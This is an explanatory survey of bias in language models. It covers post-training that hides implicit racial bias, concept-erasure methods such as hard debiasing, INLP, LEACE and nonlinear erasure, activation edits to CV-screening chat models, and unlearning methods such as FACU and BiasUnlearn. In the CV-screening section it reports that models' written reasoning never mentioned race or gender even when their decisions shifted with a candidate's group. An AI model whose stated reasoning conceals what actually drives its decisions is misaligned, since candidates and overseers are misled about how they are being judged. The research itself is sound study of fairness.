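Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, measured a racial stereotype in a model before and after post-training. They wrote 9,232 prompts in two matched forms. In the explicit form, the model rates how far it agrees that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In the implicit form, it pairs the words itself. In Llama 3 70B, post-training reduced biased answers to the explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. On the implicit prompts, where 50% would be neutral, biased answers rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

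To find out why, they examined the smaller Llama 3 8B. They took its internal vectors for "black" and "white" from the word-pairing prompts and inserted them into a new prompt, in place of the masked word in a question about whether that word refers to race or colour. The table shows how much the inserted vectors raised the probability of "color" relative to "race", so a positive number means the model represents the words more as colours:

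| Source of the vectors | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" in word pairs | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| The same words, explicitly described as colours | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| Names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake" | −0.04 | −0.35 |

Post-training changed the model's representations. Afterwards, the model represented race more strongly when names made it clear, but it represented "black" and "white" as colours in the ambiguous word pairs. Sun and colleagues propose that safety behaviour depends on the model representing race, so ambiguous prompts don't trigger it.

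Their interventions support this. When they replaced the vectors for the two words with ones from a prompt that was clearly about race, the rate of biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms lowered the rate to 42.4%. The first intervention is the cleaner test, because many of the fine-tuning examples described racial inequality and may have taught the model directly to avoid such pairings.

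The title's claim that alignment increases implicit bias needs some qualification. When names replaced the colour words, the post-trained 70B model gave biased pairings 38.5% of the time, below the neutral 50%. Part of the 91.4% may therefore reflect the symbolism of black and white as colours, which Sun and colleagues count as bias whenever a racial reading is plausible. The 8B model, which they examined internally, also gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, so it did not appear fair on direct questions.

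In the experiments with the 8B model, the vectors for "black" and "white" in word pairs carried less information about race after post-training, but the model still linked "black" with guilt and weapons. Putting the racial information back made its answers less biased. If other models work the same way, deleting group information could disable the behaviour that keeps stereotypes out of their answers.

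## Can group information be erased from a finished representation?

Concept erasure edits the vectors so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen attribute from them. A complete erasure would pass the head-retraining test, because the vectors would contain no gender information for a new head to learn. How complete an erasure appears depends on the classifier used to test it. The earliest methods remove only what can be measured along one direction. Later methods prevent every linear classifier from predicting the attribute, but a neural network can often still recover it.

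### Subtracting a gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, worked with word vectors of 300 numbers each, trained on Google News. The title comes from an analogy that these vectors produce by simple arithmetic. The paper's main method, hard debiasing, has three steps:

1. Take ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", subtract one vector from the other in each pair, and find the unit vector g along which these differences mostly lie.
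2. For every word w that is gender-neutral by definition, such as "nurse", subtract its projection on g, giving w − (w · g)g, and rescale the result to length 1.
3. For pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", replace everything outside g with the pair's average and give the two words equal and opposite components along g.

After debiasing, "babysit" is exactly as close to "grandmother" as to "grandfather". The researchers picked 218 gender-specific words to leave unchanged, with the help of a dictionary, and trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449. They used the vectors to generate 150 analogies to "she" and "he". Crowd workers judged 19% of these to be stereotyped before debiasing and 6% after it, while scores on standard tests of word similarity hardly changed.

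Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, objected that this approach depends on the classifier's list and deletes gender information that some uses, such as medicine, need. They trained new vectors with GloVe, a method that learns from how often words occur near each other, and reserved the last coordinate for gender. If w_g is that coordinate and w_a the rest of the vector, their training minimises

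J = J_GloVe − 0.8 |Σ_male w_g − Σ_female w_g| + 0.8 Σ_neutral (v · w_a)²

The middle term pushes words that are male or female by definition towards opposite ends of the last coordinate. The final term penalises neutral words for leaning in either direction along v, the average difference between male and female words in the other coordinates. Anyone who wants vectors without gender can drop the last coordinate.

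On coreference resolution, the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 30.2 F1 points with ordinary GloVe. The gap fell to 16.1 points with the gender coordinate dropped and to 15.7 with hard debiasing, so about half of it remained in both cases.

### Bias in the distances between words

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether debiasing had removed the stereotypes from these two sets of vectors. They excluded words that are gendered by definition, labelled each remaining word male or female according to which way it leaned in the original vectors, and tried to recover those labels from the debiased vectors.

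In one test, an algorithm sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters without using labels. In another, a support vector machine was trained on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested on the other 4,000. It used an RBF kernel, which means it classified each new word by its distance from the training examples. A third test counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours were male-biased and correlated that number with the word's original bias.

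| Test | Hard debiasing, before → after | Ordinary → gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters match the original lean | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.741 → 0.686 | 0.773 → 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.820 → 0.792 |

Three WEAT tests also remained statistically significant for both sets. These tests compared male and female names with words for career and family, mathematics and art, and science and art.

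The reason lies in what the subtraction does to a pair of words. The similarity of two vectors of length 1 is

w · v = (w · g)(v · g) + (everything outside g)

Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.60 and each has a component of 0.3 along g. Removing g lowers their similarity by 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, to 0.51, and rescaling both vectors to length 1 raises it to 0.56. "Nurse" is now equally far from "he" and "she" but still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". A classifier that learned from biased hiring decisions to mark down some of these words could therefore mark down the others too, without using a pronoun.

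Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed such links between neutral words and called them indirect bias. By their measure, gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". Hard debiasing works well on loosely related pairs like this one, where gender is most of what the words share, but it has little effect on close neighbours, which have much else in common.

That also limits what the neighbour test can prove. "Nurse" and "caregiver" are close partly because of what they mean, and vectors that moved them apart would be less useful. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about "chemist", which counts as male by its neighbours only because other scientific words once leaned male. Some of the 88.9% accuracy must come from topics, such as care and sport, that correlate with gender stereotypes. The test also used only the most strongly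 biased words, which are the easiest to classify. Still, Gonen and Goldberg are right that a zero on the "he"–"she" axis does not make a vector neutral, because the axis measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Instead of choosing a gender direction by hand, Ravfogel and colleagues find directions by training classifiers:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, and call its weights w.
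2. Replace every vector x with x − ((w · x)/(w · w)) w. Since w · x is now zero for every vector, the classifier gives them all the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common group.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is named after a linear classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which the classifier outputs zero. Repeating the projection matters because gender is spread over many directions. After ten learned directions were removed, a linear classifier could sort GloVe words by gender lean with 54.4% accuracy, compared with 80.7% when the ten directions removed were instead defined by pairs such as "she" and "he".

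After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had dropped from 100% to 49.3%. The clusters no longer matched gender, the three WEAT tests were no longer significant, and the kind of classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance. But a small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered a word's gender lean with 85.0% accuracy, and the neighbour correlation fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

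The same method can remove a person's gender from the vector of a biography. With BERT vectors and 300 rounds, it cut the root-mean-square gap in true positive rate between men and women across occupations from 0.184 to 0.095, but it also reduced accuracy. In each round, the researchers trained the gender classifier on people from a single occupation chosen at random. Otherwise, gender might be undetectable in the dataset as a whole but still detectable among, say, nurses.

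### Equal averages and LEACE

Each round of INLP removes a dimension from the representation, along with anything else stored there. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that a single projection along the difference between the two groups' average vectors hides group information from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why the averages determine whether a linear classifier can detect the group.

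If both groups have the same average vector, no linear predictor of group membership trained with a convex loss, such as the log loss of logistic regression, can beat the best constant predictor. A linear predictor gives each vector x a score b + w · x, and the loss penalises wrong scores. When a loss is convex, the average loss over several scores is never lower than the loss at their average, so replacing everyone's score with their group's average score cannot raise the loss. A group's average score is b + w · μ, where μ is the group's average vector. If μ is the same for both groups, the replacement gives everyone the same score, as a constant predictor would.

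Conversely, if the groups' average representations differ, adding a small linear term in the direction of that difference to the best constant predictor lowers its log loss.

This condition can also be written as a covariance. Let Z be 1 for members of one group and 0 for the other, and let p be the share with Z = 1. For each coordinate i,

Cov(Xᵢ, Z) = E[XᵢZ] − E[Xᵢ]E[Z] = pμ₁ᵢ − p(pμ₁ᵢ + (1 − p)μ₀ᵢ) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ᵢ − μ₀ᵢ)

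As long as both groups have members, the covariance is zero exactly when the averages match.

Many edits achieve this. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit (with a constant shift) that moves the vectors least in mean square:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

W "whitens" the data, which means that it removes correlations between coordinates and gives every direction the same variance. P projects onto the directions in which the whitened data correlate with Z, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. With two groups, δ = μ₁ − μ₀ and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula reduces to

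r(x) = x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − E[X])] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Each vector moves only along the line that joins the two averages, and the difference between the averages shrinks from δ to zero.

An example with two coordinates centred on zero shows the role of Σ. Suppose women and men differ on average only in g, and another coordinate, s, has variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with g. Setting g to zero for everyone would satisfy the condition. LEACE instead sets g to 0.5s, the best linear guess of g from s. This also satisfies the condition, because the groups have the same average s and therefore the same average 0.5s. It also keeps the edited vector closer to the original than setting g to zero would.

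Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT vectors of the biographies. Logistic regression could then no longer predict gender above chance, and the typical true positive rate gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the occupation classifier on the same edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two-thirds of the improvement.

One explanation is that the guarantee applies to the biographies as a whole, not within each occupation. Suppose half of the women and half of the men are nurses and the rest are surgeons. One coordinate is +1 for female nurses and male surgeons, and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons. Women and men both average zero, so LEACE leaves the coordinate unchanged, but it still reveals each nurse's gender. An occupation classifier that uses it can recognise female nurses more reliably than male ones. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore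 distinguishes LEACE's global condition from a stricter one that applies within each task category.

### What a linear guarantee misses

An example with four people shows how much group information can survive LEACE. Each person's representation is a single number x, which is −1 and +1 for the two members of group A and −3 and +3 for the two members of group B. Both groups average zero, so the covariance between x and group membership is zero and LEACE changes nothing. Logistic regression on x can do no better than give everyone a 50% chance of being in B, with a log loss of 0.69. But the rule "B if |x| is greater than 2" separates the groups perfectly.

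Even a linear rule does better than chance here. The rule "B if x is greater than 2" is right for three of the four people, missing only the one at −3. This 75% accuracy does not contradict the proof, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Logistic regression with the score x − 2 would have the same threshold, but it would give the person at −3 only a 0.7% probability of being in B. That one mistake would raise the average log loss to 1.42, about twice that of the constant prediction.

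Ranking has the same problem, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out. Suppose three members of A are at −1, −1 and 2, and three members of B are all at 0. The averages are again equal, but if each member of A is paired with each member of B, the member of B ranks higher in two-thirds of the pairs. A recruiter who interviews people in order of a linear score could still favour one group.

A neural network can compute |x| with only two hidden units, one for positive inputs and one for negative. LEACE therefore works best at the last layer, where a linear head takes the vector as input. A representation edited at an earlier layer still passes through nonlinear layers before the decision, and fine-tuning can change those layers. Steed and colleagues, for example, found that subtracting gender directions before fine-tuning left downstream bias almost unchanged.

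Belrose and colleagues suspect that linear erasure may often be enough, because networks seem to store many concepts along linear directions. They propose "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE at every layer. Each edit changes what the next layer receives, so they fit LEACE to one layer at a time, starting with the first. They tested concept scrubbing only on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, so it's unclear how well it would work for gender or race.

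### Training against an adversary

An alternative is to make the encoder hide the attribute while it learns the task. A second network, the adversary, tries to predict the attribute from h, and the encoder and head minimise

task loss − λ × adversary's loss

The encoder's objective therefore improves when the adversary predicts poorly, and λ sets the weight of this effect. The adversary can be nonlinear, so in principle the method can remove more information than LEACE does.

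Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested the method on about 160,000 tweets per dataset. Their encoders learned either to predict the sentiment of a tweet or to predict whether it mentioned another user. During training, the adversary's accuracy hovered around 50%, which is chance, so the attribute seemed to be gone. Then they froze the encoder and trained a fresh "attacker" network with the same architecture on the same data:

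| Encoder's task | Attribute of the author | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, adversary in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information, but the adversary's own score was a misleading measure of how much. On new tweets, the attacker's accuracy at predicting race from the sentiment encoder's representations was even higher, at 59.7%. The race labels came from a model that relied partly on dialect, so race was unusually easy to predict from the text.

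A likely reason for the discrepancy is that the adversary trains against an encoder that keeps changing, while the attacker trains on a fixed one. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out another explanation, that the encoder had only memorised how to hide the attribute in its training examples, because attackers also beat chance on those examples, with accuracies of 58% to 64%. Rare words seem to have contributed, because they appear too seldom in training for the adversarial process to remove the attribute from their vectors.

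Stronger adversaries did not solve the problem. Using five at once lowered the attacker's accuracy in predicting race from the sentiment encoder to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could not learn its task. Any erasure method should be tested with a new classifier, trained after the erasure is finished. Even then, a failed attack only shows that classifiers of that kind cannot recover the information.

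### When the probe learns the wrong direction

INLP and adversarial training both rely on a classifier to locate the attribute. Experiments on artificial text have shown that such a classifier may use a correlated feature instead. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* proves that this can happen even when the attribute's own features would allow perfect accuracy. Standard training favours a probe whose boundary has a wide margin, meaning that the hardest examples lie far from it. If profession and gender are correlated, giving some weight to profession can widen the margin.

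Erasing gender with a probe that also gives weight to profession can make a fair classifier unfair. Suppose a vector has one coordinate for profession and one for gender, and the head predicts "surgeon" whenever the profession coordinate is positive. Two surgeons, a man at (1, 2) and a woman at (1, −2), both get the right label. An ideal gender probe would have weights (0, 1), but the learned weights are (0.6, 0.8). Projecting out this direction moves the man to (−0.32, 0.24) and the woman to (1.6, −1.2). The head still uses only the profession coordinate, so it no longer classifies the man as a surgeon, though it still classifies the woman as one.

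Further rounds cannot undo this mixing, and each one shrinks the vectors, so a long run can destroy information the task needs. In the paper's experiments, INLP turned a classifier that had ignored the unwanted concept into one that either used it or was less accurate. Adversarial training has a related weakness. If two encodings both hold the adversary to 50% accuracy and allow perfect accuracy on professions, training will favour the one with the wider margin, even if it mixes in some gender information.

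LEACE doesn't use a probe, but correlated features still affect it. If most of the women in the data are nurses, the difference between the women's and men's average vectors includes features of nursing, and LEACE removes some of those too. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a variant, SPLINCE, that equalises the averages while preserving the covariance between the vectors and the task labels.

### Nonlinear erasure

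To stop a neural network as well, an eraser has to remove more than the difference in averages. The method in *Shielded Representations* (2023), called IGBP, starts by training a neural probe. Let f(x) be the probe's log-odds for one group, which is zero where the probe is undecided. The method then moves each vector towards that boundary:

x → x − f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

Here ∇f is the direction in which f rises fastest. In the four-person example, a probe could learn f(x) = x² − 4. The step moves the person at 3 to 2.17 and the person at 1 to 2.5, and repeating it brings both close to 2. The other two people, on the negative side, approach −2. Each location then holds one member of A and one of B, so no classifier can tell the groups apart. With real vectors, a new probe may find a boundary that the last one missed, so the method trains a series of probes.

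Other researchers use a kernel to map the vectors into a larger space, which might contain x² as well as x, and then apply linear erasure there. Belrose and colleagues note that an eraser fitted with one kernel does not protect well against another. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that this is because such an eraser only stops linear classifiers within its own space. A nonlinear classifier in that space can still recover the attribute.

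Their method, Obliviator, aims to make the vector statistically independent of group membership, so that no function of the vector correlates with it. It measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which adds up squared covariances over a large family of smooth functions. In the four-person example, x has zero covariance with group membership, but x² averages 1 in group A and 9 in group B. The covariance between x² and group membership is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 × (9 − 1) = 2, so the criterion would detect the dependence.

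Obliviator alternates between two steps. It first trains a small network to make the vectors less dependent on the attribute while preserving their dependence on the original vectors and, where available, the task labels. It then searches for functions of the new vectors that bring out the useful information without correlating with the attribute, and feeds these into the next round. In the biographies, older nonlinear methods left women and men distinguishable within each occupation. Obliviator makes the two groups overlap while keeping the occupations separate.

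This independence is not proved for real data, because the criterion is estimated from a finite sample and Akbari and colleagues assume that any dependence is smooth enough for it to detect. *MANCE* (2026) also points out that Obliviator's output may have a different number of coordinates from its input. A new head can be trained on such vectors, but the later layers of an existing model only accept vectors of the original size. *MANCE* constrains other erasure methods so that the edited vectors stay among those a model would naturally produce, which reduces the damage to other information.

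*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder must produce a code that is independent of the attribute, and the decoder must rebuild the original vector from the code and the attribute. If both succeed, the code contains all the information in the original vector except the attribute. The decoder can also rebuild the vector with a different value of the attribute, such as changing the vector for a man's biography into the one for the corresponding woman's.

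According to this paper, earlier nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees of complete erasure. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), which learns a projection that makes the groups' distributions match, also calls the problem largely unsolved. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical edit can prevent every nonlinear classifier from recovering the attribute while preserving the rest of the vector. In the worst case, the attribute could be encrypted in the vector, where an eraser could not find it. Trained networks are unlikely to encrypt gender, so the conjecture matters more for absolute guarantees than for everyday protection.

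### Editing chat models that screen CVs

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) applied the idea to chat models used to decide whom to interview. The models received pairs of CVs that differed only in signals of race or gender, such as the name, and every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In a simple set-up, the instruction worked, and interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than two percentage points in the four open models tested.

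More realistic prompts brought the bias back. When the researchers added Meta's name, location and a description of its culture, Mistral Small 24B favoured Black candidates by 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when these three models reasoned before answering. Bias returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates, although for that test the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone, with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 CVs where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's demographic group.

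Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the bias, but the bias was about as large after they deleted that language.

They then edited the open models' internal vectors while the models were running:

1. Collect a layer's vectors for texts about members of each group, using a separate, artificial dataset, and average them by group.
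2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction u.
3. Project both group averages onto u and take the midpoint, b.
4. Replace each vector v with v − (v · u − b)u, which sets its component along u to b.

If the two groups averaged 4 and 2 along u, the edit would set every vector's component along u to 3. The edit applies to race and gender, at every layer and for every word fragment. Setting the component to zero instead worked in two of the models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, presumably because zero was far from the component's normal values in those models.

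The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 in all of them, with only a small loss of general ability in most models. When the CVs contained no names but mentioned an alumni network, a proxy for race, the models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The edit also removed most of this bias, even though its directions came from texts that signalled race in other ways. Differences in prestige between the colleges were probably not the main cause, because an edit aimed at race would then be unlikely to help.

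These results measure decisions, and the paper does not report whether a probe could still detect race after the edit. It probably could, since the edit fixes the value along only one direction per attribute in each layer. The edit also does not meet LEACE's condition exactly, because the scaling in step 2 generally leaves u not parallel to the difference between the averages. Karvonen and Marks say they want to stop race and gender from influencing decisions, not to erase the concepts.

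The findings are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues, who made a chat model's word pairs less biased by restoring racial information. When two CVs differ only in signals of race, removing that information makes them nearly identical to the model, so it has little basis for treating them differently. In the word-pairing test, the model must still match "black" and "white" with other words, and it retains the learned associations between them. Neutralising race can therefore make a hiring tool fairer but still be the wrong remedy for a chatbot that writes about race.

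A related method was less successful. Karvonen and Marks report that Nguyen and Tan (2025) used it to reduce racial bias by about half in two smaller models, but it generalised poorly to differently worded prompts. Karvonen and Marks's own tests covered only Black and white candidates and two genders, and mostly left out job descriptions. Their method also requires access to a model's internal vectors, so an employer that uses a commercial model through its provider's interface can change the prompt but cannot edit the vectors.

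## Can stereotypes be unlearned by further training?

Concept erasure usually adds an operation that edits a model's vectors each time the model runs. Unlearning needs no such operation because it changes the model's weights, using gradient steps like those of ordinary training. Researchers who use unlearning against bias also mostly try to weaken stereotyped associations, such as a link between women and debt, rather than remove encoded group information as erasure does.

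Unlearning began as a way to remove private, copyrighted or harmful text from language models, and it succeeds at this if the model never produces the text again. But a debiased model must still be able to answer "women" or "men", without favouring the stereotype.

### Why gradient ascent overshoots

Ordinary training lowers the loss −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the training text. Gradient ascent raises the same loss on unwanted text, which makes that text less likely. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the stereotyped one the probability

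p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z is that answer's log-odds. If η is the learning rate, one step of gradient ascent lowers z by η(1 − p). The step is 0.2η at p = 0.8, 0.5η at p = 0.5 and 0.9η at p = 0.1. The steps grow as the stereotype weakens, and nothing stops them at 0.5, where the two answers are balanced. Too much training therefore replaces the stereotype with its opposite. The same weights also serve other purposes, so continued ascent can damage the model's language in general.

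Fine-tuning on debiased text avoids this problem because its loss has a lower limit. But *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) concludes that to reduce a model's bias this way, developers must target the biases the model already has.

### Balancing two answers

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, propose a method called Fairness-Aware Concept Unlearning (FACU), which aims for balance between the two answers. They trained three chat models on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. If p_s is the probability of the stereotyped answer and p_a that of its opposite, FACU minimises the average of

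loss = λ₁ log p_s − λ₂ log p_a + λ₃ (p_s − p_a)² + λ₄ KL

The first term suppresses the stereotyped answer by gradient ascent, the second reinforces its opposite, and the third penalises the squared gap between them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions on neutral prompts have moved from the original model's. The λs are positive weights.

The table shows the average probability of the stereotyped answer, rescaled so that the two answers' probabilities add up to 1, with the gap between them in brackets. Plain unlearning uses the same loss without the gap term, and DPO is a preference training method that developers also use to make chat assistants.

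| Method | Llama-3.1 8B | Gemma-2 2B | Phi-3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.780 (0.560) | 0.807 (0.614) | 0.709 (0.418) |
| DPO | 0.755 (0.510) | 0.766 (0.531) | 0.692 (0.383) |
| Plain unlearning | 0.695 (0.390) | 0.000 (1.000) | 0.008 (0.984) |
| FACU | 0.530 (0.059) | 0.454 (0.092) | 0.486 (0.029) |

Plain unlearning flipped Gemma-2 and Phi-3 almost completely to the anti-stereotype. FACU brought all three models close to an even balance between stereotype and anti-stereotype, and hardly changed their ability to predict ordinary text.

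The gap term doesn't guarantee that training stops at balance. The term λ₁ log p_s can fall without limit as p_s approaches zero, so the loss has no minimum. In the two-answer example, with the weights that Arzaghi and colleagues chose for Llama (λ₁ = 0.5, λ₂ = 0.25, λ₃ = 1), the gap term's pull back towards balance is strongest near p = 0.21, where it reaches 0.385. At that point, the first two terms together push away from balance with 0.447. The balance in the table must therefore also depend on the KL term and on when training ended.

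Results with parts of the loss removed only partly support Arzaghi and colleagues' conclusion that all four terms are necessary. On Llama and Phi-3, the full loss beat every partial version they tried. On Gemma-2, however, the reinforcing term alone left a gap of 0.074, smaller than FACU's 0.092, and so did the suppressing term alone.

The published gaps also equal the difference between the two average probabilities, to within rounding, so strong leanings in opposite directions can cancel out. If a model gave the stereotyped answer a probability of 0.90 on half the questions and 0.16 on the other half, the average would be 0.53, the same as for Llama after FACU. A question-by-question test indicates that the gap shrank on most questions, but it doesn't show how large the remaining gaps are. The evidence that it shrank is very strong for Llama and Gemma-2 and weaker for Phi-3 (p = 0.021).

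Much of the bias also remained on questions unlike those in training. On CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of paired stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, Llama's gap fell from 0.616 to 0.427 and Phi-3's only from 0.631 to 0.600. On BBQ, Llama's gap fell from 0.360 to 0.225 and Gemma-2's from 0.621 to 0.328. FACU therefore reduced bias on unfamiliar kinds of questions too, but the models reached near-perfect balance only on questions like those in training.

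### From balanced answers to fairer decisions

Arzaghi and colleagues then used the models to predict whether someone has a job (ACS Employment), earns more than $50,000 (Adult), or is a good credit risk (German Credit). They turned each row of a table into text such as "sex is Male. age is 31". In one setting, they fine-tuned the language model itself as the classifier by training small matrices added to it. They compared models with and without FACU on demographic parity, equalized odds and the difference in accuracy between men and women, each measured as a gap where 0 is best.

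Fairness improved in 23 of the 27 comparisons, often by very little. For Llama on Adult, the demographic parity gap fell from 0.308 to 0.303 and the equalized odds gap from 0.300 to 0.280. Llama became less fair on German Credit, where its demographic parity gap rose from 0.050 to 0.118 and its equalized odds gap from 0.130 to 0.240. Phi-3's equalized odds gap on the same data fell from 0.214 to 0.109. German Credit has only 1,000 records, so large changes in either direction could be due to chance.

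The improvements in demographic parity and equalized odds are statistically significant (p = 0.019 for each). That p-value corresponds to a one-sided sign test in which eight of nine model-and-dataset pairs improved. The test ignores the size of each change, and the nine pairs are not independent because they share three models and three datasets.

Hardt and colleagues' objection that a perfect classifier can violate demographic parity applies here too. In the employment data, 51% of men and 41% of women have jobs, so a perfect classifier would have a gap of about 0.10. The original Llama's gap was already smaller, at 0.051, and FACU reduced it to 0.045. FACU also reduced Llama's equalized odds gap from 0.275 to 0.265, which is an improvement.

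In the other setting, which resembles the head-retraining test, the language model stayed frozen and supplied vectors to a logistic regression. FACU improved 24 of the 27 comparisons, and all three exceptions were for Gemma-2 on German Credit. FACU must therefore have changed the vectors as well as the final choice of words. The effect was again mostly small. For example, Llama's demographic parity gap on Adult went from 0.302 to 0.299. The vectors very likely still reveal gender, since the input text includes it.

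Adding counterfactual copies of the task data often helped further. In the frozen setting, the combination had smaller gaps than FACU alone in 21 of 27 comparisons. For Llama on the employment data, the demographic parity gap dropped from 0.071 to 0.014. On German Credit, the copies lowered Llama's accuracy from 80.5% to 70.0%, and they lowered it by about as much without FACU.

These results are somewhat more favourable to debiasing a model in advance than those of Steed and colleagues, who saw almost no effect on biographies. But the small gains after fine-tuning are consistent with their conclusion that developers also need to work on the task data.

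### Forgetting and retaining

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, deal with overshooting differently. Their method, BiasUnlearn, has two pathways: one forgets stereotypical sentences, while the other trains the model in the ordinary way on anti-stereotypical versions. For the first they use a loss that can be written as

forgetting loss = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

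where r is the sentence's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, and β is a constant. Under plain gradient ascent, the pressure to lower log p is always 1. Here it is 2r^β / (1 + r^β), which starts at 1 and shrinks as r falls. With β = 1, it is down to 0.18 when the sentence has a tenth of its original probability.

Both pathways still push towards the anti-stereotype, so BiasUnlearn has two further safeguards. It adds a few anti-stereotypical sentences to the set to be forgotten, which partly counteracts this push. It also swaps the roles of the two sets once a type of bias falls below the neutral point, so that the model forgets anti-stereotypes and relearns stereotypes. A KL term again limits changes on unrelated text.

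The main test was StereoSet, where the stereotype score is the percentage of the time a model gives a stereotypical sentence a higher probability than an anti-stereotypical one. A score of 50 is neutral. BiasUnlearn lowered it from 67.7 to 51.7 in Llama 3 8B and from 65.2 to 49.9 in Mistral 7B. The language-modelling score, which measures how often a model ranks sensible sentences above irrelevant ones, fell by only 0.4 points in Llama and 1.4 in Mistral.

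The StereoSet figures are hard to judge because Liu and colleagues use scores on "the development set" to decide when to swap the sets, and use StereoSet's development set as their final test. If these are the same sentences, training was steered towards a score of 50 on the test itself. CrowS-Pairs is a safer check because BiasUnlearn did not train on it. Llama's scores there fell from 60.3 to 49.6 for gender, from 59.1 to 50.3 for race and from 74.3 to 52.4 for religion.

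Ordinary training on the anti-stereotypical sentences was essential. Without it, GPT-2 large's language-modelling score was 57.7 after 1,000 steps, compared with 93.0 for the full method. *BiasEdit* (2025), which trains separate networks to edit a model's weights, reports a similar result. Without the loss that protects general language ability, GPT-2 medium's language-modelling score dropped by 52 to 62 points, compared with 2 to 9 points with it.

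BiasUnlearn stores its changes in small matrices added to the original weights, which developers can copy into another model of the same shape. Liu and colleagues trained the matrices on base models and added them to the instruction-tuned versions. The stereotype score fell from 66.0 to 50.8 in Llama and from 65.2 to 53.6 in Mistral, nearly as far as when they trained the instruction-tuned models directly. The base and instruction-tuned models must store much of the stereotype in similar ways, which suggests that it dates from pretraining and that instruction tuning left it largely in place.

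The paper goes further and says that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base model "will also be essentially unbiased". The experiment doesn't test this, because the debiasing weights were added after instruction tuning. To test the claim, researchers would have to debias the base model first, fine-tune it, and then measure its bias again.

### Editing neurons and features

Some researchers try to find the parts of a network that carry a bias and change only those. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, first look for words that make a model confident about a person's group. The prompt might be "The gender of this sensitive person is", followed by a choice between "male" and "female". They measure confidence by the entropy H of the predicted probabilities. A 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and a 90–10 prediction 0.47 bits, so 1/H rises with confidence.

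They then estimate how much each neuron contributes to that confidence:

score of neuron j = a_j × average of ∂(1/H)/∂h_j as h_j goes from 0 to a_j

Here h_j is the neuron's value and a_j is the value it has on that prompt. The method holds the highest-scoring neurons at a constant value. A second version scores neurons by how much the model's choice of stereotypical words differs between groups.

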